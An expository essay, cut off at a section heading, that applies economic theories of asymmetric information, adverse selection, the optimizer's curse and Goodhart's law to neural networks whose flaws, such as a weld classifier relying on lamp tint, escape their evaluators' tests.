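# Information asymmetry without a knower in trained systems

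## Hidden quality, private information and how a system is trained

In economics, information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other about something that matters to the deal. The idea became central to the field after 1970, and George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz received the Nobel memorial prize for it in 2001. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the award, gives the standard examples: a borrower knows more than the lender about his own creditworthiness, a car seller knows more than the buyer about the car, insurance clients know more than the insurer about their accident risk, and a tenant farmer knows more than the landowner about how hard he works. In each example, someone knows what the other side does not.

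Trained systems fit this picture badly. A trained system is a program whose behaviour comes from an automatic procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until a score improves. Most are neural networks. Such a system can have a serious fault that its evaluator misses. The evaluator is whoever or whatever scores the system and selects on the score, such as a buyer, an insurer, a suite of tests or the training procedure itself. The fault is then a hidden quality, meaning a property that matters to the evaluator but that the evaluator's measure does not reveal. Calling this an information asymmetry implies that someone is better informed than the evaluator, and it is unclear who that is.

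A used car might have a gearbox that slips after an hour on the road, but a ten-minute test drive doesn't get it hot enough to slip. The owner has driven the car for three years and knows about the problem, but the buyer doesn't.

Suppose a firm trains a network on 50,000 labelled photographs to sort welds into sound and cracked. Most of the photographs of cracked welds happen to come from a workshop with yellow lamps, and the network learns a rule based mostly on the tint of the light. The firm tests the network on 5,000 more photographs from the same workshops, and it classifies 98% of them correctly. A factory with white lamps then installs the network, which passes cracked welds as sound.

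No one is clearly in the car owner's position. The firm has seen the same 98% figure as everybody else, and the engineers who ran the training know no more. An electrician could report that the lamps are yellow but has never heard of the network. The network itself is the remaining candidate, but an awkward one. Its inner workings respond to the tint of the light, so in some sense it contains something relevant. But the important fact is that tint is a bad guide to cracks, and responding to tint is not obviously the same as having that fact.

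### Akerlof's market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market that can vanish even though every car in it is worth more to the buyers than to the sellers. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. People who buy a new car do not know at first whether it is a good one. They learn by driving it, so when they sell it they can estimate its quality better than any buyer can.

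Akerlof measured quality from 0 to 2. Multiplying by 1,000 gives numbers that look like prices, so car quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000. A seller values a car at q dollars and a buyer values it at 1.5q dollars, so every sale would create value, with an average gain of $500.

Suppose the going price is p, somewhere up to 2,000. An owner sells only if the car is worth no more than p to him, so the cars on offer are those with q between 0 and p, and their average quality is p/2. Buyers cannot tell one car from another, but they can follow this reasoning. They value a car from that pool at

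1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. At $2,000 all the cars are on offer, the average quality is 1,000, and buyers will pay only $1,500. At $1,500 the best quarter of the cars leave, the average falls to 750, and buyers will pay $1,125. At $1,125 they will pay about $844. Each round takes off another quarter, and the process has nowhere to stop above zero. Raising the price beyond $2,000 does not help either, since the same cars are on offer and buyers still value them at $1,500.

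CORE Econ's textbook unit *Asymmetric information* goes through a similar sequence with ten cars and adds that real markets do not literally unravel this way. The rounds are a way to see that no price works.

How many cars go unsold depends on what they are worth to buyers and owners, and on the share of lemons. Hermalin (2014), in *Uncertainty and Imperfect Information in Markets*, gives a variant which, on the scale used here, adds $250 to what buyers will pay for any car. Half the cars then trade, at a price of $1,000, and the better half stay off the market. Autor, in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, has two kinds of car: good ones, worth $16,000 to their owners and $20,000 to buyers, and lemons, worth $8,000 and $10,000. If lemons make up 40% of the cars or fewer, buyers will pay the $16,000 that owners of good cars require, and all the cars can trade. If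 lemons make up half, the average car is worth only $15,000 to a buyer, so owners of good cars won't sell.

The damage comes from each owner comparing his own q with p, which means that a buyer who offers less gets a worse car as well as a cheaper one. Rasmusen (2005), in *Adverse Selection*, infers that an owner's willingness to sell at the average price is itself evidence against the car's quality. Economists call it adverse selection when the people who accept an offer are worse for the party making it than the whole group would be. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks in a footnote that "private information" refers more to the cause of the trouble and "adverse selection" more to the consequence. The distinction is useful because the same consequence might have another cause.

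### What private information is

Game theorists define better information precisely, as a finer information partition. A player's information partition sorts the possible states of the world into groups, so that the player can tell apart states in different groups but not states in the same group. The gearbox has two possible states, sound and faulty. The owner's partition is {sound}, {faulty}, and the buyer's is the single group {sound, faulty}. The owner's partition is finer because it splits the buyer's group and doesn't merge any states that the buyer can tell apart.

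Rasmusen (2009) formally defines "better information" as a finer partition, and *Moral Hazard* (1999), a set of lecture notes, defines the informed player as the one who has it. Private information is therefore a distinction between states that one player can act on and another cannot.

This definition does not mention minds. Yildiz (2024) builds the same structure from a function that maps each state of the world to a signal, as a thermometer does, and groups together all the states that produce the same signal. Computer scientists have applied notions of this kind to machines since the 1980s. Halpern and Moses (1984), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, argued that it is useful to attribute states of knowledge to groups of processors when designing the rules by which they communicate. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, used what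 they called an external, information-based notion of knowledge. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, describe the standard view, in which the designer of a system ascribes knowledge to its parts without assuming that the parts compute what they know.

The word "knows" does appear when game theorists put the definition into English. Rasmusen explains an information set as the positions in a game that a player knows might be the actual one. Yildiz acknowledges that the model's assumptions suit a very clear-minded individual, who knows what she knows and what she does not, and who can work out everything that follows. So the model began as an idealisation of a thinking person, but the mathematics does not require one, which is why people can try applying it to a network.

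A model of private information needs a player. A gearbox is either faulty or sound, and a function that maps each of these states to the gearbox's condition produces a partition as fine as the owner's. Yet nobody calls the gearbox an informed party, because it makes no moves and has nothing to win or lose. A network is harder to classify. Its outputs vary with its inputs and inner states, which looks a bit like making moves. Partitions can't settle whether that is enough to make it a player, let alone one with something to gain from an evaluator's mistake.

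"Better informed" is also relative to a subject. In Yildiz's running example, Ann sees the price of bread with an error of −1, 0 or +1, while Bob sees the exact price but nothing of Ann's error. Bob is better informed about the price. Over all the states, though, neither has the finer partition, because Ann's reading sometimes reveals the error (a reading of −1 can only mean a price of 0 and an error of −1), which Bob never learns. The weld firm's engineers likewise have a great deal of information that nothing inside their network reflects. The network can still be better informed than they are about a particular property, so the comparison has to go one property at a time.

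### Uncertainty that everyone shares

A party can be ignorant without being on the wrong side of an asymmetry, because the other party may be equally ignorant. In Hermalin's example of this common ignorance, a farmer and a commercial granary sign a futures contract before the season starts, when neither knows what the weather will be. Economists can often analyze such markets with textbook methods, by treating grain if it rains and grain if it does not as separate goods with separate prices.

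In the game theorists' version, nature moves first and no player sees the move. Rasmusen classes this as incomplete but symmetric information, and he cites a model by Harris and Holmstrom in which workers differ in ability and do not know their own. In his poker examples, when all the cards are dealt face down and nobody may look, there is a great deal of uncertainty but no private information. Players gain private information once they can look at their own hands. He also lists a variant in which players hold their cards against their foreheads, so that everyone can see a hand except the person who has it. This last case is relevant to networks because it shows that the person or thing that has a property can be the only party without information about it.

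Shared ignorance can even be useful. Rasmusen imagines two cautious workers whose employer will pick one at random to fire, who gets 0, and promote the other, who gets 100. If they agree beforehand to pool the money, each can count on 50. If an outsider offers to reveal who will be fired before they have made the agreement, they should refuse to listen, because the worker who will be promoted would then have no reason to share. Similarly, Akerlof found that trade returns to his car market when sellers and buyers share the same estimate of each car.

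The weld network may well belong here, with the farmer and the granary, because no party to the sale has observed its fault. Nobody is exploiting anybody, but the ignorance is still harmful because cracked welds pass inspection.

### How training sets a network's weights

A neural network performs a long chain of simple calculations. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every one of these numbers by a separate multiplier, adds up the products, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces a single number that the firm reads as the probability of a crack.

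The multipliers are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training and are the same for every photograph. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ from one photograph to the next.

At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training then repeats one operation many thousands of times. The procedure runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes a training score from the distance between the answers and the labels. For each weight it works out whether a small increase would make the score better or worse, and it nudges all the weights in the direction that helps. If L(w) stands for the average error when the weights are w, one step is

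new w = w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

The labels and whatever the firm wants from its welds influence the weights only through L. Suppose one setting of the weights makes the output depend on cracks, another makes it depend on lamps, and both give the same error on the training photographs. Then the score gives no reason to prefer the setting that uses cracks. Where the procedure starts and the details of how it takes its steps determine which setting it reaches.

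Engineers use a held-out test, a set of examples kept out of training, to detect a network that has in effect memorised its training pictures and does badly on others. The test does not detect a network's reliance on the tint of the lamps, because the held-out photographs come from the same workshops and the tint goes with the cracks in those too. Akerlof began his paper with buyers who judge a purchase by some market statistic, and a test score is a similar kind of statistic. But his sellers had a reason to bring poor goods to such a market, whereas nobody in the weld firm chose to offer a bad network.

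Researchers can look beyond a network's score with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. A researcher might run 10,000 photographs through the weld network, record one layer's activations for each, and label each record with the colour of the lamps. She leaves the network unchanged and trains a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, on 8,000 of the records, then tests it on the other 2,000. If it identifies the lamp colour much more accurately than guessing would, the activations carry that information.

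Somebody has to supply the labels for a probe of this kind, so it finds only what a person has already thought to look for and can identify independently. Even when a probe works, the network's own output may not depend on what the probe detected.

### Two analyses and four conditions

What does it take, then, for a quality to be hidden? One answer treats it as a relation between two things, a measure and a property. Write M(s) for what the measure reports in state s, and Q(s) for the true quality in that state. Quality is hidden from the measure if there are two possible states, s and t, with

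M(s) = M(t) but Q(s) ≠ Q(t).

The weld network is a case of hidden quality, since a network that depends on cracks and one that depends on lamps could both score 98%. This holds even if nobody knows which of the two the network depends on.

The rival answer also requires a third element, a party whose partition puts s and t into different groups and who can act on the difference. The car qualifies because its owner is such a party. The weld network qualifies only if it has such a party too, and the only candidate so far is the network itself.

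This affects which remedies can work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Spence showed how people with private information can prove their quality through costly actions, and Stiglitz showed how the uninformed side can draw the information out by offering a menu of contracts and observing who picks which. Unlike a better test, both methods need someone on the other side who can tell s from t.

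There is also a good deal of room between "nobody knows" and "the network knows". When people talk of a network that has hidden information, they could have any of four conditions in mind:

- There is a measurement gap, a difference between what a measure reports and the property it stands for, whether or not anyone knows of it. The 98% is an example.
- The network carries the information, in the sense that some state inside it correlates with the fact that the measure misses, as tree rings correlate with the age of a tree. Perhaps the activations in one layer look different on just those photographs that the network gets wrong.
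- The information drives behaviour. The output changes because of that internal state, so that the network gives, say, less confident verdicts on those photographs.
- The network, or someone, knows of the fault, in whatever sense the owner knows about his gearbox. Philosophers disagree about how much this adds to information that drives behaviour.

In the used car example, all four hold together, so there is no reason to distinguish them. In a network, some can hold without the others. A gap can exist when nothing inside the network correlates with it, and an internal state can correlate with the gap without affecting the output.

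## Whether adverse selection needs someone who knows the quality

Akerlof's car market shrinks because each owner compares the quality of his own car with the going price. Removing the owner's knowledge of its quality, while changing as little else as possible, helps show how much the shrinkage depends on that knowledge.

### Owners as ignorant as their buyers

If the cars in Akerlof's market had sat in a warehouse since they left the factory, their owners would know no more about them than anyone else. With the same numbers as before, every owner would value his car at the average, 1,000, and ask for at least that much. Buyers value any car 50% more than its owner does, so they would pay up to 1,500. Any price in between would suit both sides, and every car would trade. Some buyers would get very bad cars and some owners would give up very good ones, but both sides would gain on average.

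The change removed both the owners' knowledge of quality and any connection between quality and their asking prices, so it doesn't prove that the market can fail only when someone knows the quality.

Suppose instead that half the owners drove their cars hard and the other half drove gently. A hard-driven car is worth 600 to a buyer and a gently driven one is worth 1,400, but buyers can't tell them apart. The owners don't know what condition their cars are in either, and have never considered how driving affects it. But the gentle drivers happen to grow fond of their cars and won't sell for less than 1,200, while the hard drivers think of a car as a tool and ask 400.

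A buyer who expects a random car from this mix will pay at most 1,000. No gentle driver sells at that price, so every car on offer is worth 600. Once buyers notice this, they won't pay more than 600, and only the hard-driven half of the cars are sold. The gently driven cars go unsold, although each is worth 200 more to a buyer than its owner is asking. The better goods leave the market, as they do in Akerlof's version, even though nobody knows the quality of any car.

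The outcome also depends on what buyers can see. If every car came with a driving record, buyers would offer up to 1,400 for the gently driven ones, and all the cars would trade. The owners' fondness for their cars prevents trades only because it is linked to how the cars were driven, which buyers can't see and so can't factor into their offers.

### Willingness to pay and cost

Insurance economists have a general framework for such cases, which Einav and Finkelstein (2011) explain with three curves in *Selection in Insurance Markets*. Potential buyers of a policy are ordered by how much they would pay for it, from most to least. The demand curve shows what each person would pay. The marginal cost curve shows the claims the insurer can expect from each person, and the average cost curve shows the average claims of everyone up to that point in the order.

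Selection is adverse when marginal cost falls as willingness to pay falls, so the people keenest to buy cost the most to supply. In most markets, the cost of making a product doesn't depend on who buys it, but in insurance it depends on the buyer's own risk. A change in the price of insurance therefore changes the average cost of providing it, because it changes who buys.

Competing insurers end up charging the average cost of the people who buy, because they would lose money if they charged less and lose customers to a rival if they charged more. But whether a policy is worth providing to someone depends on that person's own cost. When people who are willing to pay less for insurance also cost less to insure, average cost is higher than marginal cost. The price can then be more than some people would pay, even though they would pay more than they cost to insure.

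Adverse selection can happen without insurers understanding it. Einav and Finkelstein note that many health insurers simply base the new price on the average cost of the previous period. If the customers who cost least to insure leave each time the price rises, it rises again, and in a bad case the market shrinks until nobody is left. They cite Cutler and Reber's study of such a spiral in a health plan for Harvard University employees.

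The textbook model with which they begin does assume that people know their own risk. Everyone dislikes risk to the same degree, so those who know that they are likelier to suffer a loss will pay more. The question is whether the result needs that assumption, and a small example of theirs is a good place to check. It has three types of people:

| Type | Share of population | Expected claims | Would pay up to |
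|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (men) | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 2 (women) | 60% | 5 | 20 |
| 3 (men) | 30% | 4 | 7.5 |

If insurers must charge everyone the same, the price that breaks even is

0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2

and everyone buys. Now let insurers set separate prices for men and women. Women pay 5. The average claims of all the men come to (0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.4 = 8, which is the price that Einav and Finkelstein give for men. Type 3 men would pay only 7.5, so they stay out. That leaves the type 1 men, whose claims average 20, so the insurer has to go up to 20 to break even with them, and they will still pay it. The type 3 men go without a policy that is worth 3.5 more to them than it would cost to provide.

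Einav and Finkelstein use the example to show that letting insurers price on an extra fact can make things worse. It also shows that adverse selection can exist without doing harm. At the common price of 6.2, the people willing to pay the most already cost the most to insure, but nobody was priced out.

The insurer's costs and the prices do not depend on why type 1 men would pay 30. They may know that they are ill, or they may all work in foundries where it is customary to take out a generous policy and where dust is damaging their lungs but no one has noticed.

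The men's ignorance would matter for measuring how much has been lost. Einav and Finkelstein measure the loss by what people would pay. If type 3 men have no idea of their own risk, 7.5 might be a poor guide to what a policy is worth to them, which would make the figure of 3.5 doubtful. So using the model to measure welfare requires people to judge their own risk soundly, but using it to predict who buys and at what price does not.

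### An insurer with the facts on file

Insurers, supposedly the uninformed side of the British annuity market in the 1990s, had useful information that they left out of their prices. A retired person who buys an annuity pays the insurer a sum of money in return for an income until death, so customers who live longer cost the insurer more. At the time, people who had saved in tax-favoured pension accounts had to use a large part of their savings to buy an annuity, but they could choose among several kinds.

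Finkelstein and Poterba (2006), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using 'Unused Observables' in Insurance Markets*, studied 52,824 customers who bought annuities from one of the largest sellers between 1988 and 1998. The records showed which of them had died by February 2004. For a given kind of annuity bought at a given time, the company set its prices by age and sex alone. It also had each customer's postcode, but neither it nor its competitors used postcodes in pricing.

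A British postcode covers about forty people, and the public census has no figures for areas that small. So Finkelstein and Poterba matched each postcode to its ward, a district of about 9,000 residents, and looked up the ward's levels of education, types of occupation and rates of long-term illness in the 1991 census. Their test rests on two equations:

C = Xβ + Wα + ε

L = Xγ + Wδ + μ

C is how much insurance a person buys, and L is the insurer's resulting loss. X stands for everything the insurer uses to set its prices, and W is a characteristic it doesn't use. The last term in each equation is whatever remains unexplained. If α and δ both differ from zero, then W helps to predict both purchases and losses among people who face the same prices. Finkelstein and Poterba treat this as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that information is symmetric. Instead of using the linear equation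 for L, they estimated how the ward's characteristics were related to the chance of dying at any given time among people still alive.

Customers from better-off wards lived longer. A man of 65 who bought his annuity in 1994 and was alive in 1998 had an estimated 10.7% chance of dying in the next five years if his ward had an average share of educated residents. The estimate was 9.7% if that share was one standard deviation above average, and 9.3% if the ward had a similarly high share of managers and professionals.

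People from these wards also bought slightly larger annuities. A one standard deviation higher share of educated residents was associated with an initial payment only 0.13% to 0.22% larger. Finkelstein and Poterba think their figures probably understate the problem, because differences between wards account for only 11% to 26% of the variation between individuals in the characteristics they looked at.

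A larger annuity may have made people live longer by giving them more reason to look after themselves. Economists call this kind of change in behaviour due to insurance moral hazard, and the two equations can't rule it out. Finkelstein and Poterba doubt that it explains much, because British men in higher social classes also had lower death rates before the age of 55, when few of them could have been drawing an annuity.

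They conclude that the market worked "as if there were asymmetric information". They use "asymmetrically used information" to mean facts that an insurer observes, or could observe, but does not use in its prices. The insurer prices customers from rich and poor wards alike, and the effect on the market is much the same as if it couldn't tell them apart.

Finkelstein and Poterba conjecture that companies ignore useful facts they already have most likely because they fear bad publicity and new regulation. According to a 2013 revision of their paper, newspapers ran headlines such as "Postcode Prejudice" when insurers first proposed to price by postcode in 2003. One large insurer, Legal and General, started doing so in 2007, and most of the others followed within a few years. By 2010, a 65-year-old man in London received about 4% less a year for his £100,000 than a man of the same age in Glasgow.

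Einav and Finkelstein suggest caution about using the term "asymmetric information" when a correlation between cover and claims disappears once a researcher controls for something the insurer knew all along, even if the consequences for the market are the same. They also wonder whether the usual worries about adverse selection, and the usual government remedies, are relevant when insurers leave an important risk factor out of their prices. This seems a fair point about annuities, since the insurers could fix at least part of the problem by using data from their own files, and eventually did.

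The study is weaker evidence about the buyers. People know roughly how well off they are, and some may have inferred that they would probably live a long time and bought more for that reason. Finkelstein and Poterba call this active selection. In passive selection, people buy more for some other reason that goes with a long life, such as a dislike of risk. The link between purchases and the rate of long-term illness in a ward favours active selection a little, because illness has less to do with taste than income does. But healthy wards also tend to be rich, so the data can't separate the two. The study shows that the market is worse off in either case, but not that the buyers were ignorant.

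### Buyers who know their risk and cause no trouble

Whether or not knowledge is necessary for adverse selection, it isn't sufficient, because people differ in other ways too. Suppose people know their own risk, which economists can't observe, and also vary in how cautious they are. Higher risk and greater caution both lead people to buy more insurance. But cautious people tend to drive carefully and see a doctor early, which lowers their claims. As a result, the people who buy more insurance may not have higher claims.

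With Z₁ for risk and Z₂ for caution, the parts of cover and loss that the price doesn't explain are

ε = π₁Z₁ + π₂Z₂ + noise

μ = ρ₁Z₁ + ρ₂Z₂ + noise

where π₁, π₂ and ρ₁ are positive and ρ₂ is negative. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent of each other, and the noise in each equation is independent of everything else, the covariance of the two is

π₁ρ₁Var(Z₁) + π₂ρ₂Var(Z₂)

The first term is positive and the second negative, so they can cancel. People who buy more insurance then cost no more than people who buy less, even though everyone knows their own risk perfectly. This is why Finkelstein and Poterba distrust the older test for asymmetric information, which only checks whether ε and μ are correlated.

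If caution has the larger effect, the people most eager to buy insurance are the cheapest to insure, which economists call advantageous selection. Einav and Finkelstein give two examples from the United States. Finkelstein and McGarry found that people who took more precautions were more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. Fang, Keane and Silverman found advantageous selection in the private policies that supplement Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, possibly because people with greater cognitive ability buy more cover and spend less on health care.

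Advantageous selection can also do harm, by causing too much insurance. Suppose a policy costs 2 to administer and there are equal numbers of cautious and careless people. Cautious people claim 2 on average and would pay up to 10, while careless people claim 6 and would pay up to 7. The total cost is 4 for a cautious customer and 8 for a careless one, so the break-even price is 6 and everyone buys. The careless customers get insurance that is worth 7 to them but costs 8 to provide. They pay only 6, and the cautious customers cover the other 2.

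The same trait can even raise sellers' costs in one market and lower them in another. Richer people live longer, and they buy more of both annuities and life insurance. Finkelstein and Poterba point out that richer customers therefore cost annuity sellers more and life insurers less. These customers might know as much about their health in one market as in the other.

### The case for a hidden knower

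Textbooks often make private information part of the definition of adverse selection. Rasmusen writes that under adverse selection the agent has private information about his type, or about the state of the world, before he agrees to a contract. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987) defines the term in nearly the same way. The definition suits its subject well, a regulated firm that knows its costs better than the government does and earns extra profit from the difference.

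The fond car owners are not a case of adverse selection on this definition, though one could treat this as a dispute about a word. Milgrom (1987) evidently used the term differently, since he titled a working paper *Adverse Selection Without Hidden Information*. A more interesting reply is that all the examples so far may have an informed chooser after all. The gentle driver knows how he drives and how fond he is of his car, the annuity buyer knows where she lives, and the cautious person can tell that he is cautious.

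This is correct in the game theorists' sense. Here, a state of the world consists of the car's condition and its owner's fondness for it. The owner can tell whether he is fond of the car, and the buyer can't. Since fondness is correlated with good condition, the owner has evidence about the condition that the buyer lacks, though he never treats it as evidence.

This makes the claim almost empty. If people's choices vary with quality in a way the price doesn't reflect, the choices must depend on something the price doesn't reflect. If we call that private information, every case of adverse selection involves some, but it no longer follows that anyone is aware of a fault, or even that a person has the information.

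Suppose a company auctions its old cars. Years ago a clerk gave each car a minimum price based only on prestige, 1,200 for directors' cars and 400 for couriers' cars. The directors drove gently and the couriers didn't, so the cars are now worth 1,400 and 600, as before. The clerk has since retired, and the bidders can't see who drove which car. A computer withdraws every car whose highest bid is below its minimum. The bidders end up with the couriers' cars at no more than 600 each, and the directors' cars go unsold. Unlike the owner who knows about his gearbox, nobody at this auction knows which cars are better.

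The outcome depends on the asking prices, and knowledge matters only when it affects them. If the gentle drivers learned about gearboxes but still asked 1,200, the market would stay as it was. Suppose instead that, without learning anything, they stopped being fond of their cars and asked 400. Buyers would pay up to 1,000 for the mix, so every car would trade.

Still, the opposing view is right that knowledge makes the correlation much sturdier. The fondness of gentle drivers happens to correlate with good gearboxes, but a change of fashion could end that. An owner who knows that his gearbox slips will adapt. If buyers start paying extra for cars with new tyres, he can fit new tyres and sell the car with the same gearbox. So an informed chooser explains, as coincidence does not, why a correlation survives attempts to remove it.

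### Unknown talent and private effort

The examples so far have a choice that goes with quality. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, supplies a comparison case, in which the quality is unknown to everyone and someone does have a secret, but the secret is about something else. A manager has a certain talent, η, which neither he nor his possible employers know. They share the same estimate of it. In each period t he produces

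yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

where aₜ is his effort and εₜ is luck. Employers see the output but not the effort. They pay in advance, and competition among them pushes the wage up to the output that they expect.

The manager wants to seem talented, and hard work helps because the employers might mistake its results for talent. Say they estimate his talent at 50 and expect an effort worth 10. He produces 70. They subtract the 10, leaving 60 for talent plus luck. If they give this figure the same weight as their earlier estimate, the new estimate is 55. If he had secretly put in an effort worth 12, he would have produced 72, and the new estimate would have been 56.

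But the employers can work out how much effort a manager in his position will find worthwhile, and they subtract that amount from his output when they judge his talent. So in equilibrium he gains nothing from the effort. If he slacked off, though, they would attribute the drop in output to a lack of talent. Holmstrom compares his position to a rat race. Over the years, the employers become more certain how talented he is and each new result changes their estimate less, so his effort falls towards zero.

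The model therefore has a hidden quality and an information asymmetry, but no adverse selection. The manager knows his effort and the employers don't, but they could infer nothing about his talent from his effort that they haven't already taken into account. This is also true in a variant where talent multiplies effort. The manager then works harder when people think he is able, but the employers share that opinion, so the wage already reflects it. Young managers may work too hard and older ones too little, but that is a problem of hidden action, and the employers' estimate of talent is right on average.

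### The condition, and whether training meets it

The condition that these cases point to can be written down. Let D be 1 if an item comes onto the market (or a person takes up the offer) and 0 if not. Q is its quality and X is everything that the price already uses. Then, as a matter of arithmetic,

E[Q | D = 1, X] − E[Q | X] = Cov(D, Q | X) / P(D = 1 | X)

The left side of the equation is the average quality of what the buyer gets minus the average quality of the whole group. Selection is adverse when this difference is negative, which requires a choice that correlates with bad quality among items with the same price. No term in the equation represents what anyone knows. In the market with fond owners, the covariance is −200 and half the cars are on offer. Dividing −200 by one half gives −400, and the cars on offer have an average quality of 600, compared with 1,000 for all cars. For an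 insurer, low cost takes the place of high quality.

Trade suffers only if D also responds to the terms of the deal. If the owners of good cars would not sell at any price, buyers would pay 600 for the rest, and nobody would miss a sale they wanted. The market fails when good items stay out but would have entered on better terms.

Once a firm has trained a network, it can choose whether to sell it, just as the fond car owner chooses whether to sell the car. Suppose a firm trains twenty networks to inspect welds, and all of them score 98%. It keeps ten for its own factories and will sell them only for a high price, because its staff have got used to them. These happen to be the ones it trained on photographs from many workshops, with varied lighting. The ten that it sells rely more on the tint of the light. The buyer therefore faces adverse selection, although no one at the firm knows that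 tint matters.

A network in use can come closer to making the choice itself. Suppose the factory with white lamps lets the network refer doubtful photographs to a human inspector. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show cracks, and the network confidently passes all 100 as sound because the light is white. It is unsure only about photographs with a yellowish reflection, none of which shows a crack. If it refers the 200 photographs it is least sure of, it decides the other 800 and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. If it refers 500, the error rate on the rest rises to 20%. Referring more photographs leaves a worse pool, much as a lower price does in Akerlof's market. If the network's confidence went with its accuracy, the same arrangement would produce advantageous selection. The direction of selection depends on how the referrals correlate with the errors, and the network needn't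 have any view about its own reliability.

Training is different because networks don't choose whether to enter it, so good ones can't withdraw. Selection happens on the evaluator's side, where the training procedure keeps whatever improves the score. If the tint of the lamps is easier to learn than the shape of a crack, the procedure may well settle on tint more often than not, and the resulting networks can be worse than their scores suggest.

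## How selecting on an imperfect score causes harm when nobody knows the truth

Training uses a score to pick one setting of a network's weights out of an enormous number. Anyone who picks by an imperfect score can expect the chosen option to be somewhat worse than its score suggests, even if the score is right on average and nobody is hiding anything.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) starts with three options that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average, the analyst expects 0.85 and gets zero. With 30 worthless options, the average disappointment would be about 2.0, and with 100, about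 2.5.

Nobody knows the options' true values, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the analyst acts only on the highest estimate, which here is highest only because of its error.

The analyst hasn't made a bad choice, since no option was better. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. Commenters on the post compare this curse with the winner's curse in bidding, where the firm that bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

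The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the analyst then picks the best option more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that when the true values are 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and his expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are 3 apart, he picks it 98% of the time and his expected disappointment is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

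### How far to discount a score

Write G, for goal, for the true quality of a candidate, and suppose that the score is M = G + error. The error averages zero and is independent of G, and both are normal. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line with slope Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Because the error is independent of G, Cov(G, M) is simply Var(G). If μ is the average quality of all the candidates, a candidate with score m has an expected quality of

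E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

The fraction at the end lies between 0 and 1, so the formula shrinks every score toward the average. Smith and Winkler's three options are all worthless, so Var(G) is zero and the formula replaces every score with the average.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 candidates whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the test's error also has a variance of 1. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 3.5. Half of the variance in scores comes from true quality, so the winner's expected quality is half the top score, or about 1.8.

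The search still helped, because a candidate picked at random has an average quality of 0. A perfect test would have found one with a quality of 2.5. With a less accurate test, the winner's score is higher but its expected quality is lower. If the error's variance were 3 instead of 1, the top score would rise to about 5.0 and the winner's expected quality would fall to about 1.25.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods for adjusting the estimates, which in this simple case means applying the formula. If every candidate's error has the same variance, the adjustment lowers the evaluator's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. If the variances differ, it can change which candidate she chooses. For example, a candidate with a score of 3 on a test with error variance 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one with a score of 2 on a test with error variance 1 has an expected quality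 of 1. The evaluator needs a fair idea of how accurate her tests are, but she doesn't need anyone who knows a candidate's true quality.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

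Regressional Goodhart is the effect the shrinkage formula describes. Someone who selects for a high score selects partly for true quality and partly for error, even when nobody knows the true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law because it occurs with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. The gauge works well in ordinary weather, so records from those conditions don't show the problem. This can happen even when nobody knows more than the person reading the gauge. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think that Bayesian reasoning can deal with regressional Goodhart but that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

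Causal Goodhart happens when the evaluator's own action breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, an engineer chooses a windy valley for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this requires no uncertainty. The engineer may know what effect the windmills will have, in which case nothing is hidden from anyone.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Like the car owner, a breeder is an informed party, because he knows what the authorities pay for and that his snakes came from a cage.

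Only this last form appears to need a knower, but results can look adversarial without one. Suppose a farmer pulls up every weed that doesn't look like wheat. After enough seasons, the remaining weeds will look like wheat. The weeding causes this resemblance, though the weeds may seem to be hiding from the farmer. Training is more like the weeding than the cobra bounty, at least as long as nothing inside the network responds to how the evaluator scores it.

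### When harder selection makes things worse

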